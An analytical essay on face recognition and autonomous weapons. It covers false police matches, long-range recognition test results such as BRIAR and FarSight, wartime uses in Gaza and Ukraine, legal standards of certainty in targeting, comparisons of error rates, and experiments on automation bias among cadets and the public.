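In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor image from the shop's security video with his old driving-licence photograph. Police then showed a set of photographs that included his to a security contractor, who picked him out although she had seen only the same video, not the theft itself. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, again after a false match and a photo line-up. Prosecutors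 dropped both cases.

The software had searched a huge collection for the face most like the suspect's, so even a wrong result was likely to resemble the suspect. The line-ups were therefore not an independent check. Suppose a witness would pick out the real thief 90 percent of the time and a randomly chosen innocent person 1 percent of the time. The witness's choice multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. If the software selected the innocent person for looking like the thief, the witness might pick them half the time, and the multiplier falls to 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8.

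An officer on the street can get better evidence by asking who the person is, but that doesn't always settle the matter quickly. A man named Thompson, who later brought a legal challenge against the Metropolitan Police, showed officers several identity documents after a false alert. According to the South East Londoner, they still held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him.

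## Face recognition at long range and in war

British police choose where to put their cameras, and most of the people they scan walk past at close range. A weapon used against one particular person might have to match his face to an old photograph from a drone hundreds of metres away, through hot air, while he tries to stay hidden. Researchers have measured the effects of distance, height and turbulence. They have much less data on people who hide, and the armies that already use face recognition have not published error rates.

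### Why the lens matters more than the distance

Face recognition gets worse with distance mainly because a faraway face covers too few pixels. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 volunteers who stopped and faced a third-floor camera about 100 metres away. They compared the images with videos the volunteers had recorded indoors on a phone.

Through a zoom lens, each face was about 210 by 250 pixels, and four recognition programs missed only 0.6 to 2.5 percent of the volunteers at thresholds meant to give a false-match rate of 0.1 percent. The researchers had set those thresholds on a different collection of faces, so the real false-match rate may have differed. Through an ordinary lens at the same height and distance, each face was about 18 by 22 pixels. At the threshold where the false-match and miss rates are equal, both were 37 to 44 percent, little better than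 the 50 percent that guessing would give.

A long lens therefore solves much of the problem at 100 metres, but a camera zoomed in on one face can't show who is standing nearby.

At longer range, warm and cool pockets of air bend light, which makes a face ripple and blur. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, tested programs on long-lens video of cooperative people against a list of 48,000. They set the threshold so that 1 percent of searches for people not on the list gave a false alarm. Recognition was still possible at 300 metres, even in strong turbulence, but was much worse from 650 metres.

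### The BRIAR tests

The largest public body of results comes from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (2025) describes 1,173 volunteers whom researchers filmed from the ground, masts, roofs and drones, at distances of up to 1,000 metres and downward angles of up to 50 degrees. Another 587 people, photographed only indoors, are extra entries in the lists that recognition programs search.

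In the outdoor sessions, volunteers inside a ten-metre square stood, walked around, pretended to use a phone or carried a backpack. One session took place near Chicago in January, when cold and snow damaged some of the equipment. Some volunteers also wandered around a mock street with a parked car and a café.

Identifying people in aerial footage is very hard, even for humans, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field. One of the research teams in BRIAR developed a system called FarSight for such conditions. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines the face with body shape and gait, the way a person walks. FarSight scores each separately and relies more on body shape and gait when it estimates that the face image is poor. The results below are for the difficult videos, which were taken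 at long range, from steep angles or by drones.

| Evidence used | Right person accepted, face visible | Right person accepted, face hidden or too small | Listed person missed in a search, face visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 66.4% | 30.7% | 57.1% |
| Gait | 66.3% | 61.2% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | 55.4% | 47.8% | 83.1% |
| All three | 83.1% | 65.0% | 44.9% |

The two "accepted" columns are for verification, which checks whether someone is a particular person, at a threshold that would wrongly accept 0.1 percent of other people. The last column is for searching a whole list, with false alarms for 1 percent of people who are not on it. The standard for "visible" was low, since the head only had to be 20 pixels high.

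Adding gait and body shape to face recognition cut the misses in verification from 33.6 to 16.9 percent. When the face was hidden or too small, gait alone did almost as well as all three together.

Software that tries to undo turbulence helped much less, raising face verification from 62.9 to 64.1 percent in a separate test on an earlier version of the data. It can also invent facial details that the real person doesn't have. Liu and colleagues reduced that risk by training the restoration and recognition programs together.

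These figures date from May 2025, and current software can probably do better. *TransFIRA+* (2026) notes that many BRIAR frames look badly degraded but are still recognisable to modern programs. This helps accuracy but could make human review harder, because a reviewer may see only a blur.

### Why face-only and combined scores must not be mixed

FarSight's long-range accuracy is 66.4 percent using the face alone and 83.1 percent when it combines the face with other information, such as gait. The combined system needs far more information about each person on the list. BRIAR's standard list holds about 90 photographs and 11 video tracks per person, including videos of them walking. An army looking for an enemy commander may have only one old photograph, which doesn't show how he walks.

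The combined score also depends on the body staying the same. Aykac, Brogan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* that each volunteer took part for only one day. The volunteers changed clothes between the list pictures and the test videos, so a program couldn't identify them by their clothing, but one day was too short for their weight, facial hair or gait to change much.

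The summary of FarSight's progress mixes results from two kinds of test. Liu and colleagues report that verification improved by 34.1 percentage points over their earlier system. That figure is for hidden faces, while the gains they report alongside it for the two kinds of list search are for visible faces. The mixing makes little difference here, because verification improved by 34.4 points for visible faces.

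In a NIST test with one frontal photograph per listed person, FarSight missed 32 percent at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, while two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 percent. Liu and colleagues do not state whether FarSight used only the face in that test. The 32 percent can't be compared directly with the 57.1 percent in the table because the lists were different.

### From a test score to a crowd

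A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is very high for a weapon that searches a crowd. Suppose 10,000 people who are not on the list and ten who are walk through a drone's view, all with visible faces. At FarSight's combined search setting, the system would wrongly flag about 100 people and find between five and six of the ten:

**100 / (100 + 5.5) = 95 percent of alerts wrong**

The Metropolitan Police had one false alert per 273,000 faces in 2026, using a list about 20 times longer than BRIAR's. A long-range system could approach that rate by raising its threshold, but it would then miss even more than the 45 percent it misses now. FarSight's published results do not show how many more.

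### Conditions the tests leave out

One gap in the evidence is how well face recognition works with old photographs. BRIAR's reference photographs were taken on the same day as its test videos, and Komaty and colleagues recorded their two sessions only weeks apart. Neither tests recognition from a ten-year-old photograph of someone who has spent some of those years in a war.

BRIAR's published scores are also limited to visible light, so they don't measure face recognition by infrared in the dark. The programme's cameras recorded some infrared video, but it has held that back for later research.

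The most important omission is probably people who don't want to be recognised, since Hom and colleagues explicitly left evasion out of their test. Their results for news footage hint at the problem. The people in it were celebrities with no particular reason to hide, but they often faced away from the camera. The best program missed 20 percent of them, compared with 5 percent or fewer of the people in five other sets of video, such as one from an airport concourse. In 2015, the best program had missed 62 percent of the people in the news footage.

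An enemy could also try to make the system recognise the wrong person. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) notes that neither BRIAR nor FarSight tests resistance to such tricks, which include realistic masks. It also distinguishes masks meant to deceive from ordinary face coverings. A weapon would need to make the same distinction, because a person may wear a scarf simply to keep out dust.

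The volunteers also look unlike the people in many war zones. In the third and fourth BRIAR collections they were overwhelmingly white, and those in *GaitFace* mostly had light skin. False match rates for British police software varied greatly by ethnicity at low thresholds, so an error rate measured on these volunteers could be badly wrong for a crowd in Gaza or Somalia.

### Gaza and Ukraine

The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israel was using face recognition on Palestinians in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told the paper that the programme began as a search for hostages and grew into a search for people with ties to Hamas. It used software from Corsight, whose later product did well in the National Physical Laboratory's test. The officers said that the software worked poorly on grainy footage and partly covered faces, and that it sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as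 wanted militants.

The best-known case involves Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet. In November 2023 soldiers pulled him out of a crowd at a checkpoint as he was heading south with his family. He said they beat and interrogated him for two days before returning him to Gaza without an explanation. Officers said that cameras had scanned his face and that his name was on a list of wanted people. If so, the software recognised him correctly and any mistake was in the list, so a more accurate camera would not have prevented his detention.

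Ukrainian officials have used Clearview AI, an American face search engine that searches billions of photographs copied from the internet, including many from a Russian social network. Reuters reported in March 2022 that the defence ministry had begun using it and that possible uses included identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints. By mid-April, according to The Washington Post, officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers, and volunteers had notified the families of 582 dead soldiers.

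Nobody has published how many of the matches were wrong, so neither number is an accuracy rate. A huge database makes wrong matches more likely. The police software in the National Physical Laboratory's street test made about one false match per 59 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of ten billion photographs would produce about 170 false matches, though a stricter threshold would reduce the number. Injury and decay also make faces harder to match. Clearview's chief executive told Reuters that the company's software worked on damaged faces, but research for the US Department of Energy had found that decomposition made face recognition less effective.

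These reports describe detentions and identifications, but none documents an attack on someone whom software had picked out by face. In *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025) wrote that armies had reportedly used other biometric data for targeting but that little was known about the use of face recognition. Details of its alleged use in Gaza were contested. Rosenzweig and Pacholska expected attacks based on face recognition soon, partly because the Pentagon had by early 2023 bought face-recognition software to help small drones find targets.

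### Identity and lawful target status

In a conventional war between states, soldiers don't need to know each target's identity, because a uniform is normally enough to make someone a lawful target. Rosenzweig and Pacholska therefore expect armies to use face recognition mainly for killing particular people, and against fighters who dress as civilians.

Civilians lose their legal protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, which includes travelling to an attack and returning from it. A farmer who plants a bomb on Monday and goes to market on Thursday has the same face on both days, but on Thursday he is generally not a lawful target. Rosenzweig and Pacholska accept that identity is irrelevant for people who fight only occasionally, because their conduct is what counts.

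Identity matters more for members of an armed group. According to Rosenzweig and Pacholska, the prevailing view is that an army may attack them much as it may attack soldiers, even when they are not fighting. A face match can connect a person in view with earlier intelligence about his role. But the intelligence may be wrong or out of date, and Rosenzweig and Pacholska warn that armies could kill people for what they once did, after they have stopped being a threat. An army also must not attack a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, even if it is certain who he is.

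A match can therefore be right or wrong, and separately the person may or may not be a lawful target.

| | The person is a lawful target | The law protects the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Match is correct** | The intended attack, if it also meets other rules such as those on harm to bystanders | The right person, but an attack on someone who has, for example, surrendered |
| **Match is wrong** | The wrong person, but generally no breach of the law of war | An attack on a civilian, whose legality depends on how well the attacker checked |

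A face-recognition test counts every result in the top row as a success and every result in the bottom row as a failure, but the legal assessment depends mostly on which column the result is in.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska think face recognition can be lawful without being perfect, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target but need not guarantee the result. They add that using software that is too unreliable could violate a duty of care. They found no public information about the threshold any army requires.

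They compare an operation in which a drone recognises the target and a commander on the ground orders the attack with one in which the drone recognises the target and attacks by itself. They see no legal difference if the commander acts at once on the match without checking anything. For now they regard a human check as the main safeguard in poor conditions, but they see no need for one if the software is more accurate than people, especially when time is short. They put human accuracy at 97.53 percent.

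That is a weak basis for removing the person. The figure comes from a 2017 trade-press item about a company's software and appears to describe how well people match pairs of ordinary web photographs. It does not distinguish false matches from misses. If people falsely matched 2.47 percent of strangers with a target's photograph, they would pick out about 250 people in a crowd of 10,000. A machine could be less accurate overall than people and still make far fewer false matches, or the reverse.

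### Bias and the case for precision

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, made a well-known argument against targeting by face in *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, an article for the International Committee of the Red Cross. He warns that software trained mostly on one group may treat everyone else as outliers and misclassify them. Civilians can't appeal against a missile strike as they could against a biased loan decision. Investigators may also never learn which groups the software misclassifies, because they often can't establish who died in a war or whether the dead were lawful targets.

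Some of his evidence dates from around 2018 and is out of date. He cites police trials in which 95 percent of matches were wrong, and a figure of 98 percent for London's Notting Hill Carnival. At deployments around Notting Hill in August 2026, one of 221 alerts was false. He also cites a test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress, disproportionately Black and Latino, with police photographs. Amazon objected that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80 percent, when it recommended 95 percent for police work. Another study he uses measured how well software guessed a person's gender, which is a different task from recognising the person.

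His main argument is that governments should judge weapons by what the technology can do today, without counting on later fixes, and it doesn't depend on those numbers. By that standard, the case against close-range recognition is weaker than it was, but at long range the miss rates are still high and the test volunteers are still mostly white.

The case for face recognition is that it could make attacks more precise. Rosenzweig and Pacholska argue that it could spare bystanders who might otherwise die in a larger operation to confirm a target's identity, and that software doesn't get tired or frightened. They also quote a proposal to scan crowds for both known fighters and known non-combatants.

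This argument is much stronger if the match is a final check on someone whom other evidence has already singled out. Suppose an army thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a man outside a house is the commander it is looking for. FarSight's face verification accepts the right person 66.4 percent of the time and a wrong one 0.1 percent of the time, so a match multiplies the odds by 664 and raises the chance that he is the commander to more than 99 percent. If he is the commander, the check would fail to match him about a third of the time, and the army would lose an opportunity but wouldn't kill a stranger.

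But the 0.1 percent is an average over other volunteers, and the man outside the commander's house may well be his brother. If a brother would match 5 percent of the time (an invented figure), the multiplier falls from 664 to about 13. There is then a 93 percent chance that the man is the commander and a 7 percent chance that he is the brother.

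## What error rate autonomous targeting could be allowed

Soldiers sometimes fire on evidence that leaves more than a 7 percent chance of killing the wrong person, although a 7 percent chance of killing a commander's brother instead of the commander sounds unacceptable. Any limit on an autonomous weapon's error rate needs a basis for comparison, and the usable numbers from different cases measure different things.

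| Case | Counted as an error | Divided by | Rate | Kind of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US forces, Gulf War, 1991 | 107 Americans hit by American fire | 615 American combat casualties | 17% | Share of casualties |
| US tank crews in training | Shots at friends | All attempted direct-fire shots | 11% | Per engagement |
| HARM missiles, 1991 | 4 known strays | 1,000 or more launches | 0.4% | Per engagement |
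| US warships in the Gulf, to July 1988 | 1 airliner shot down | About 50,000 airliner flights | 0.002% | Per encounter, roughly |
| Patriot, 2003 | 2 allied aircraft shot down | 11 engagements | 18% | Per engagement |
| Patriot, 2003 | 2 allied aircraft shot down | 41,000 sorties | 0.005% | Per encounter, roughly |
| Lavender, as reported | People wrongly marked | People in the sample checked | 10% | Like per engagement |
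| London police cameras, 2026 | 17 false alerts | 2,878 alerts | 0.6% | Like per engagement |
| London police cameras, 2026 | 17 false alerts | 4.65 million faces | 0.0004% | Per encounter |
| FarSight, long-range search | False alarms | Searches for people not on the list | 1%, set by the testers | Per encounter |

Only rates of the same kind can be compared, and even then few pairs match well. The two face-recognition rates per encounter match best, because both count false alarms per unlisted person, though the lists differ in length. The two aircraft rates per encounter are similar, but they rest on one and two events, and most of the flights never came near a decision to fire. The tank crews' 11 percent and Patriot's 18 percent could easily reflect the same underlying rate, since Patriot's figure comes from only 11 engagements. The 17 percent from the Gulf War can't be compared with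 any other row.

No two rows in the table compare people and a machine on the same task. The published Maven figures do, but their meaning is too unclear to include them.

### Working backwards to a required rate

The base-rate formula can also run in reverse. If a weapon will meet N non-targets and its owner will accept fewer than W wrong attacks on average, the error rate per encounter, f, must satisfy:

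**f < W / N**

The coalition flew 41,000 sorties over Iraq in 2003. To expect fewer than one wrong engagement across that many sorties, a system would need an error rate below one in 41,000 per sortie. Patriot's rate was about one in 20,500, so halving it would have brought the expected number down to one. But an average of one still leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one shootdown. A 95 percent chance of none requires a rate of about one in 800,000, roughly 40 times lower than Patriot's. The Defense Science Board similarly warned that even very improbable failures could cause fratricide with so many aircraft in view.

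The calculation for a weapon searching a town for named people needs more assumptions. Suppose the weapon has five faces on its list and attacks whenever one matches. If it scans 20,000 other residents on ten different days each, that makes 200,000 encounters. To expect fewer than one wrong attack, its false-match rate must be below one in 200,000 per encounter, or one in a million per comparison, since each encounter involves five comparisons.

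FarSight's long-range verification results used a false-match rate of one in a thousand, which would produce about 1,000 false matches in this town. The London cameras would pass easily, because they produced one false alert per 273,000 faces with a watchlist of about 18,000 photographs, or about one per five billion comparisons. Current software can therefore already distinguish five wanted people from everyone else in a town, at close range and with good photographs.

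Relatives are harder to distinguish from targets than strangers are. If each of the five targets has three brothers in town, and each brother has a 5 percent chance of matching at some point (an invented figure), the weapon would attack 0.75 brothers on average. The list may also be wrong. If one name in ten doesn't belong on it, as in the reported check of Lavender, the five names would include 0.5 wrong ones on average. Together, these errors would cause an average of 1.25 wrong attacks, which is more than the whole allowance, even without counting strangers mistaken for targets.

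### What the law requires

The law of war does not specify an acceptable error rate. Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. Attackers must also do everything practically possible in the circumstances to verify the target.

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. The protocol binds 174 states, but not the United States. The Pentagon denied in its 2015 law-of-war manual that any such legal presumption existed, but reversed this position in July 2023. Its commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

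An attack can be lawful despite some doubt about the target. Michael Schmitt, a military-law scholar, explains in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the test is what a reasonable attacker would do in the circumstances. An international tribunal used a similar test in 2003 in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. In Schmitt's view, the tolerable doubt grows with the value of the target and shrinks with the harm a mistake would do. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) had already argued against treating certainty as a single threshold.

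The earlier calculation for Patriot crews, put in general form, shows why a single threshold would be hard to set. Let p be the chance that the target is real, V the harm that a successful attack prevents and C the harm that a mistaken one does. Attacking does more good than harm on average if:

**p > C / (C + V)**

Suppose soldiers see a man digging beside a road. If he is a farmer, they kill one innocent person. If he is burying a bomb, they prevent half a death on average. They should then be at least 67 percent sure. If the bomb would kill ten, the formula gives 9 percent. (The law doesn't really convert everything into lives, and soldiers can often wait or warn him.)

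A sliding scale is also dangerous because frightened people overestimate V. The cell that killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul believed it was stopping a second massacre at the airport, and under a sliding scale that fear would have made a weaker identification acceptable.

Armies and governments use phrases that sound exact to describe how certain an attacker must be. American targeting rules define positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful, and Israel said it applied the same standard in Gaza in 2014. For strikes away from recognised war zones, the Obama administration required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The first Trump administration reportedly still required near certainty that no civilians would be hurt, but only reasonable certainty that the target was present.

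Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* distinguishes being sure a named man is present from being sure he is a lawful target. The presidential policy set a standard only for his presence and left his status to lower-level rules. A face match likewise can help establish that he is present, but not that he is a lawful target. The article also argues that where commanders have days to decide and plenty of intelligence, the law may require something close to certainty even without such a policy.

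Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, has proposed definite standards of proof for different situations because he thinks they would make "reasonable" easier to apply. Autonomous weapons strengthen his case, because somebody has to choose a numerical threshold before the weapon can work, and an engineer will choose it if lawyers and commanders don't.

Laboratory tests measure the error rate f, but the relevant quantity in law is p, the chance that a particular target is lawful, which also depends on the base rate of lawful targets. A cap on the expected number of wrong attacks for a specified mission, place and period would therefore be more useful than a limit on f, provided that commanders still had to cancel attacks that looked wrong, even when the cap had not been reached.

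In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical drone that recognises armoured vehicles 99 percent of the time but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He suggests flying it only at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it 500 feet from schools. The drone would then meet fewer buses and do less harm if it hit one, but it would still misidentify the same share of those it met, so f would stay at 10 percent. The plan depends on knowing where the schools are, and in Minab the American target list recorded a school as part of a naval base.

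### Doing at least as well as people

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines should have to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. If they did, in his view, using them would save civilians and might even be a moral duty.

Arkin's most important reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who is unsure may shoot first out of fear of dying, whereas a robot can hold fire even at the risk of being destroyed. Robots could also have better sensors and combine more information, and they need not feel anger or fall into the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators suspected aboard the *Vincennes*. Arkin thought all this was achievable "but not soon and not easily", and at first only in narrow situations alongside soldiers. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international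 standards.

Human performance leaves room for improvement. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one 2011 case, soldiers at an outpost that had been attacked every day for a week saw four people who appeared to be digging on a nearby ridge, one apparently with a slung weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one girl and wounded several others.

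CNA proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. If the autonomous ones do so less often, using them might count as a feasible precaution. CNA also warns against judging them only by whether they follow rules. In an early study, self-driving cars were never at fault but crashed five times as often as ordinary cars, because they didn't allow for other people's bad driving. An autonomous weapon could similarly break no law and still kill more civilians than human soldiers would.

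International lawyer Marta Bo argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that machines' error rates lack a human baseline for comparison, because armies have no good statistics on how often soldiers attack the wrong people. States have also not agreed on what error rate would be too high. A machine may perform worse in a new place than it did in testing. People and software increasingly make targeting decisions together, so it makes little sense to give each a separate error rate.

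The missing statistics are a serious problem today, but armies could collect them, and their absence equally weakens the claim that machines are worse. A stronger objection is that a lower error rate per encounter doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. A weapon with a fifth of the soldiers' error rate that meets ten times as many people will make twice as many wrong attacks. The main advantage Arkin sees in machines, that they can wait before firing, also disappears when the weapon is protecting people. A Patriot battery or a cruiser that waits puts its crew at risk, and waiting would have done the same to the soldiers at the outpost in Afghanistan.

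Software could provide some of the benefit without attacking autonomously. Devitt and colleagues want software that recognises civilians and protected buildings and warns the people about to fire. Its false alarms would delay attacks instead of causing them, so it could be useful even with an error rate far too high for a weapon.

### A stricter standard for machines

In CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, gives a reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people. Different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Identical weapons share their flaws, so they can all fail together. When a group of F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line, all of their onboard computers shut down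 because nobody had tested for the crossing.

An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are spread out or happen all at once. Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons, each with a 0.1 percent chance per day of attacking the wrong target. If their errors are independent, the army can expect one wrong attack a day, and the chance of more than ten in a day is about one in 100 million. Now suppose the weapons share a flaw that has a 0.1 percent chance per day of making them all attack the wrong target. The average is still one wrong attack a day, but on one day in a thousand, on average, there are 1,000.

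People can share mistakes too. The Army trained all its Patriot crews to trust the same software, and several people on the *Vincennes* believed the same false report. Unlike human error, a software flaw can be removed from every copy with a single update, but only once somebody has found it and fixed it. Tests had shown Patriot's misclassifications well before 2003, but the problem had not been fixed. An enemy who finds a flaw first can trigger it on purpose, and then the error rate from peacetime tests no longer predicts the error rate in combat.

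Bo notes that in medicine, people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from doctors. That describes people's attitudes but doesn't show that they are right. Shared flaws are a better reason for strictness, but they don't imply any particular value of f. In the example, halving the chance of the flaw would still leave 1,000 wrong attacks when it appeared. Limiting how much damage a flaw can do before someone stops it would be more effective.

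Scharre compares four weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. A Harpy, an Israeli munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself on its first target. A semi-autonomous drone could also search widely, but a person would have to approve each target. A fully autonomous drone could keep attacking the wrong radars until it ran out of missiles. Even if all four used the same recognition software, the fully autonomous drone should have to meet the strictest limit on errors or carry fewer missiles.

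### No attacks on people at any error rate

Some critics would reject even a machine that never misidentified anyone. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) describes and rejects one of their arguments, that a person who decides to kill must face risk or suffer psychologically for it. Others say that death by machine is undignified. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft objects on grounds of accountability, because a court can question a soldier but not a program.

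*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story of Scharre's that helps explain the appeal of this view. In Afghanistan, a young girl herding goats walked around his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team didn't shoot her. A machine programmed to kill combatants might have shot her, perhaps legally, and an accuracy test would have counted that as correct.

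Heller answers that critics compare machines with an idealised human, when real soldiers are biased, angry and afraid. Heller adds that the law already excuses people who kill civilians by honest mistake, so a lack of accountability counts against machines only if machines make it worse. Bo accepts that this accountability gap exists but thinks no one should treat it as inevitable. She wants accountability to cover the errors of the whole system of people and machines, and warns that courts may wrongly blame operators.

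Evidence about errors can't refute a principle that doesn't depend on them, but it can show what harm the principle might allow. If machines ever became much better than soldiers at sparing civilians, a ban on using them against people would mean accepting deaths that the machines could have prevented. Supporters can reply that nobody has demonstrated such a machine, and that governments would interpret any permission too broadly. They also have to say which weapons the ban covers. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) separates weapons that target people from those that target objects. Objects are easier to recognise and sometimes have nobody inside, though a weapon that attacks only tanks will still kill their crews.

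### Missed targets and the setting

Limiting wrong attacks means missing more targets. In the earlier example of a weapon searching among 10,000 ordinary vehicles, a stricter threshold prevented nine wrong attacks but let three more targets escape. The stricter threshold is better unless missing a target does more than three times as much harm as attacking the wrong vehicle. How the two harms compare depends mostly on where the weapon is.

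Over open sea, failing to shoot down a missile can be disastrous, and waiting is dangerous. If a hit would kill 37 sailors, as the attack on the *Stark* did, and a mistaken shot would kill two friendly aircrew, the formula gives a threshold for firing of a 5 percent chance that the object is a missile. If the object could instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to 89 percent.

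CNA lists air defence among the settings where a weapon will rarely encounter civilians or can easily identify them, but the *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner is a reason to doubt that. Autonomous fire is easiest to justify in air defence if airliners are staying away, friendly aircraft return by agreed routes and the weapon engages only objects that fly in ways no crewed aircraft can. The last condition would prevent the weapon from firing on a jet descending toward its carrier, but also on some cruise missiles, which a person would then have to judge.

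**Vehicles near friendly units.** Suppose a weapon meets friendly vehicles 10,000 times in a battle and correctly attacks 200 enemy ones. If 11 percent of its attacks could be wrong, matching the tank crews' rate, it could make about 25 wrong attacks, or one per 400 encounters with friendly vehicles. Few soldiers would agree to fight beside it. To average fewer than one wrong attack per battle, it would need an error rate below one in 10,000 encounters.

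Friendly vehicles can broadcast their positions, which is why CNA considers fratricide an easier problem than civilian casualties. If those broadcasts would block 95 percent of wrong shots, the recognition software could be allowed an error rate of one in 500. But if the network failed, as Link 16 did for three hours on the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the same software would make about 20 wrong attacks in 10,000 encounters instead of one. It should therefore stop firing autonomously whenever the network is down. Civilian drivers don't broadcast their positions, so the one-in-500 rate is acceptable only where there are no civilian drivers.

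**Individuals among civilians.** Targeting individuals among civilians combines the lowest base rate with the weakest evidence. In the imaginary town, relatives and a faulty list were enough to use up the permitted errors, even with excellent face recognition. The weapon would also have to recognise when a man had surrendered, was wounded or had stopped fighting. Arkin and Bo both describe this problem as unsolved, and there is no published error rate for it, so no one can yet show that such a weapon would meet even a generous limit. The harm from missing a target is also usually too small to justify the risk. Unless the man is about to attack, an army that fails to recognise him today can look again tomorrow or send someone to check.

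## What human judgment would have to involve

A human check is worthwhile only if it catches mistakes. In these cases, people made some of the errors themselves and accepted others that software had made, but they also stopped a few attacks in time. All of the cases would satisfy a rule that only requires a person to take part in the decision, so that requirement can't explain why some ended well and others badly.

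### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose software proposes 100 wrong targets. In 80 of them the evidence itself is misleading, such as a drone image in which a farm truck really does look like a rocket launcher. In the other 20 the software has misread an image that a person would read correctly. A reviewer who sees only the same images might catch 90 percent of the 20 but just 10 percent of the 80:

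**20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.1 = 26 caught**

A reviewer with a separate source, such as a patrol near the truck, might catch 90 of 100 wrong targets. That would let 10 wrong attacks through, compared with 74 for a reviewer without a separate source.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the split between 80 and 20. If most of the software's mistakes were obvious to people, a reviewer looking at the same image would catch most of them. But developers will probably remove the obvious mistakes first, so as the software improves, a larger share of its remaining errors will be ones that fool people too.

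A person who can only veto attacks doesn't directly add wrong ones, but an army may relax the software's settings because somebody will be checking. Suppose the software proposes 100 wrong targets at a strict setting, and the army lowers the threshold until it proposes 200. A reviewer who catches 26 percent of those will let 148 through, which is more than the strict setting would have produced with no reviewer.

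### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice while sorting pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. They randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

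People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

The result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The AI was right about half the time, so many of the changed answers were improvements. The participants also did little better than guessing, with 53 percent correct in practice compared with 50 percent by chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

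Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public. To check this, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
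|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The third row is the most useful, because the second includes trials where the advice was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. By either measure, the cadets made fewer than half as many errors of commission as the public. They also considered how well tested the adviser was, which the public hardly did.

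Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people refuse good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This is doubtful because their count seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. They counted 516 cadet trials, close to the total of 524 easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have had AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

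The lower rate for cadets may not carry over to combat. Nobody in the study was in danger, and the two groups answered three years apart. The cadets also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Patriot operator saw the software's label first. The study also couldn't measure errors of omission, which resemble what happened on the *Gettysburg* and among the staff who expected Maven to flag old data.

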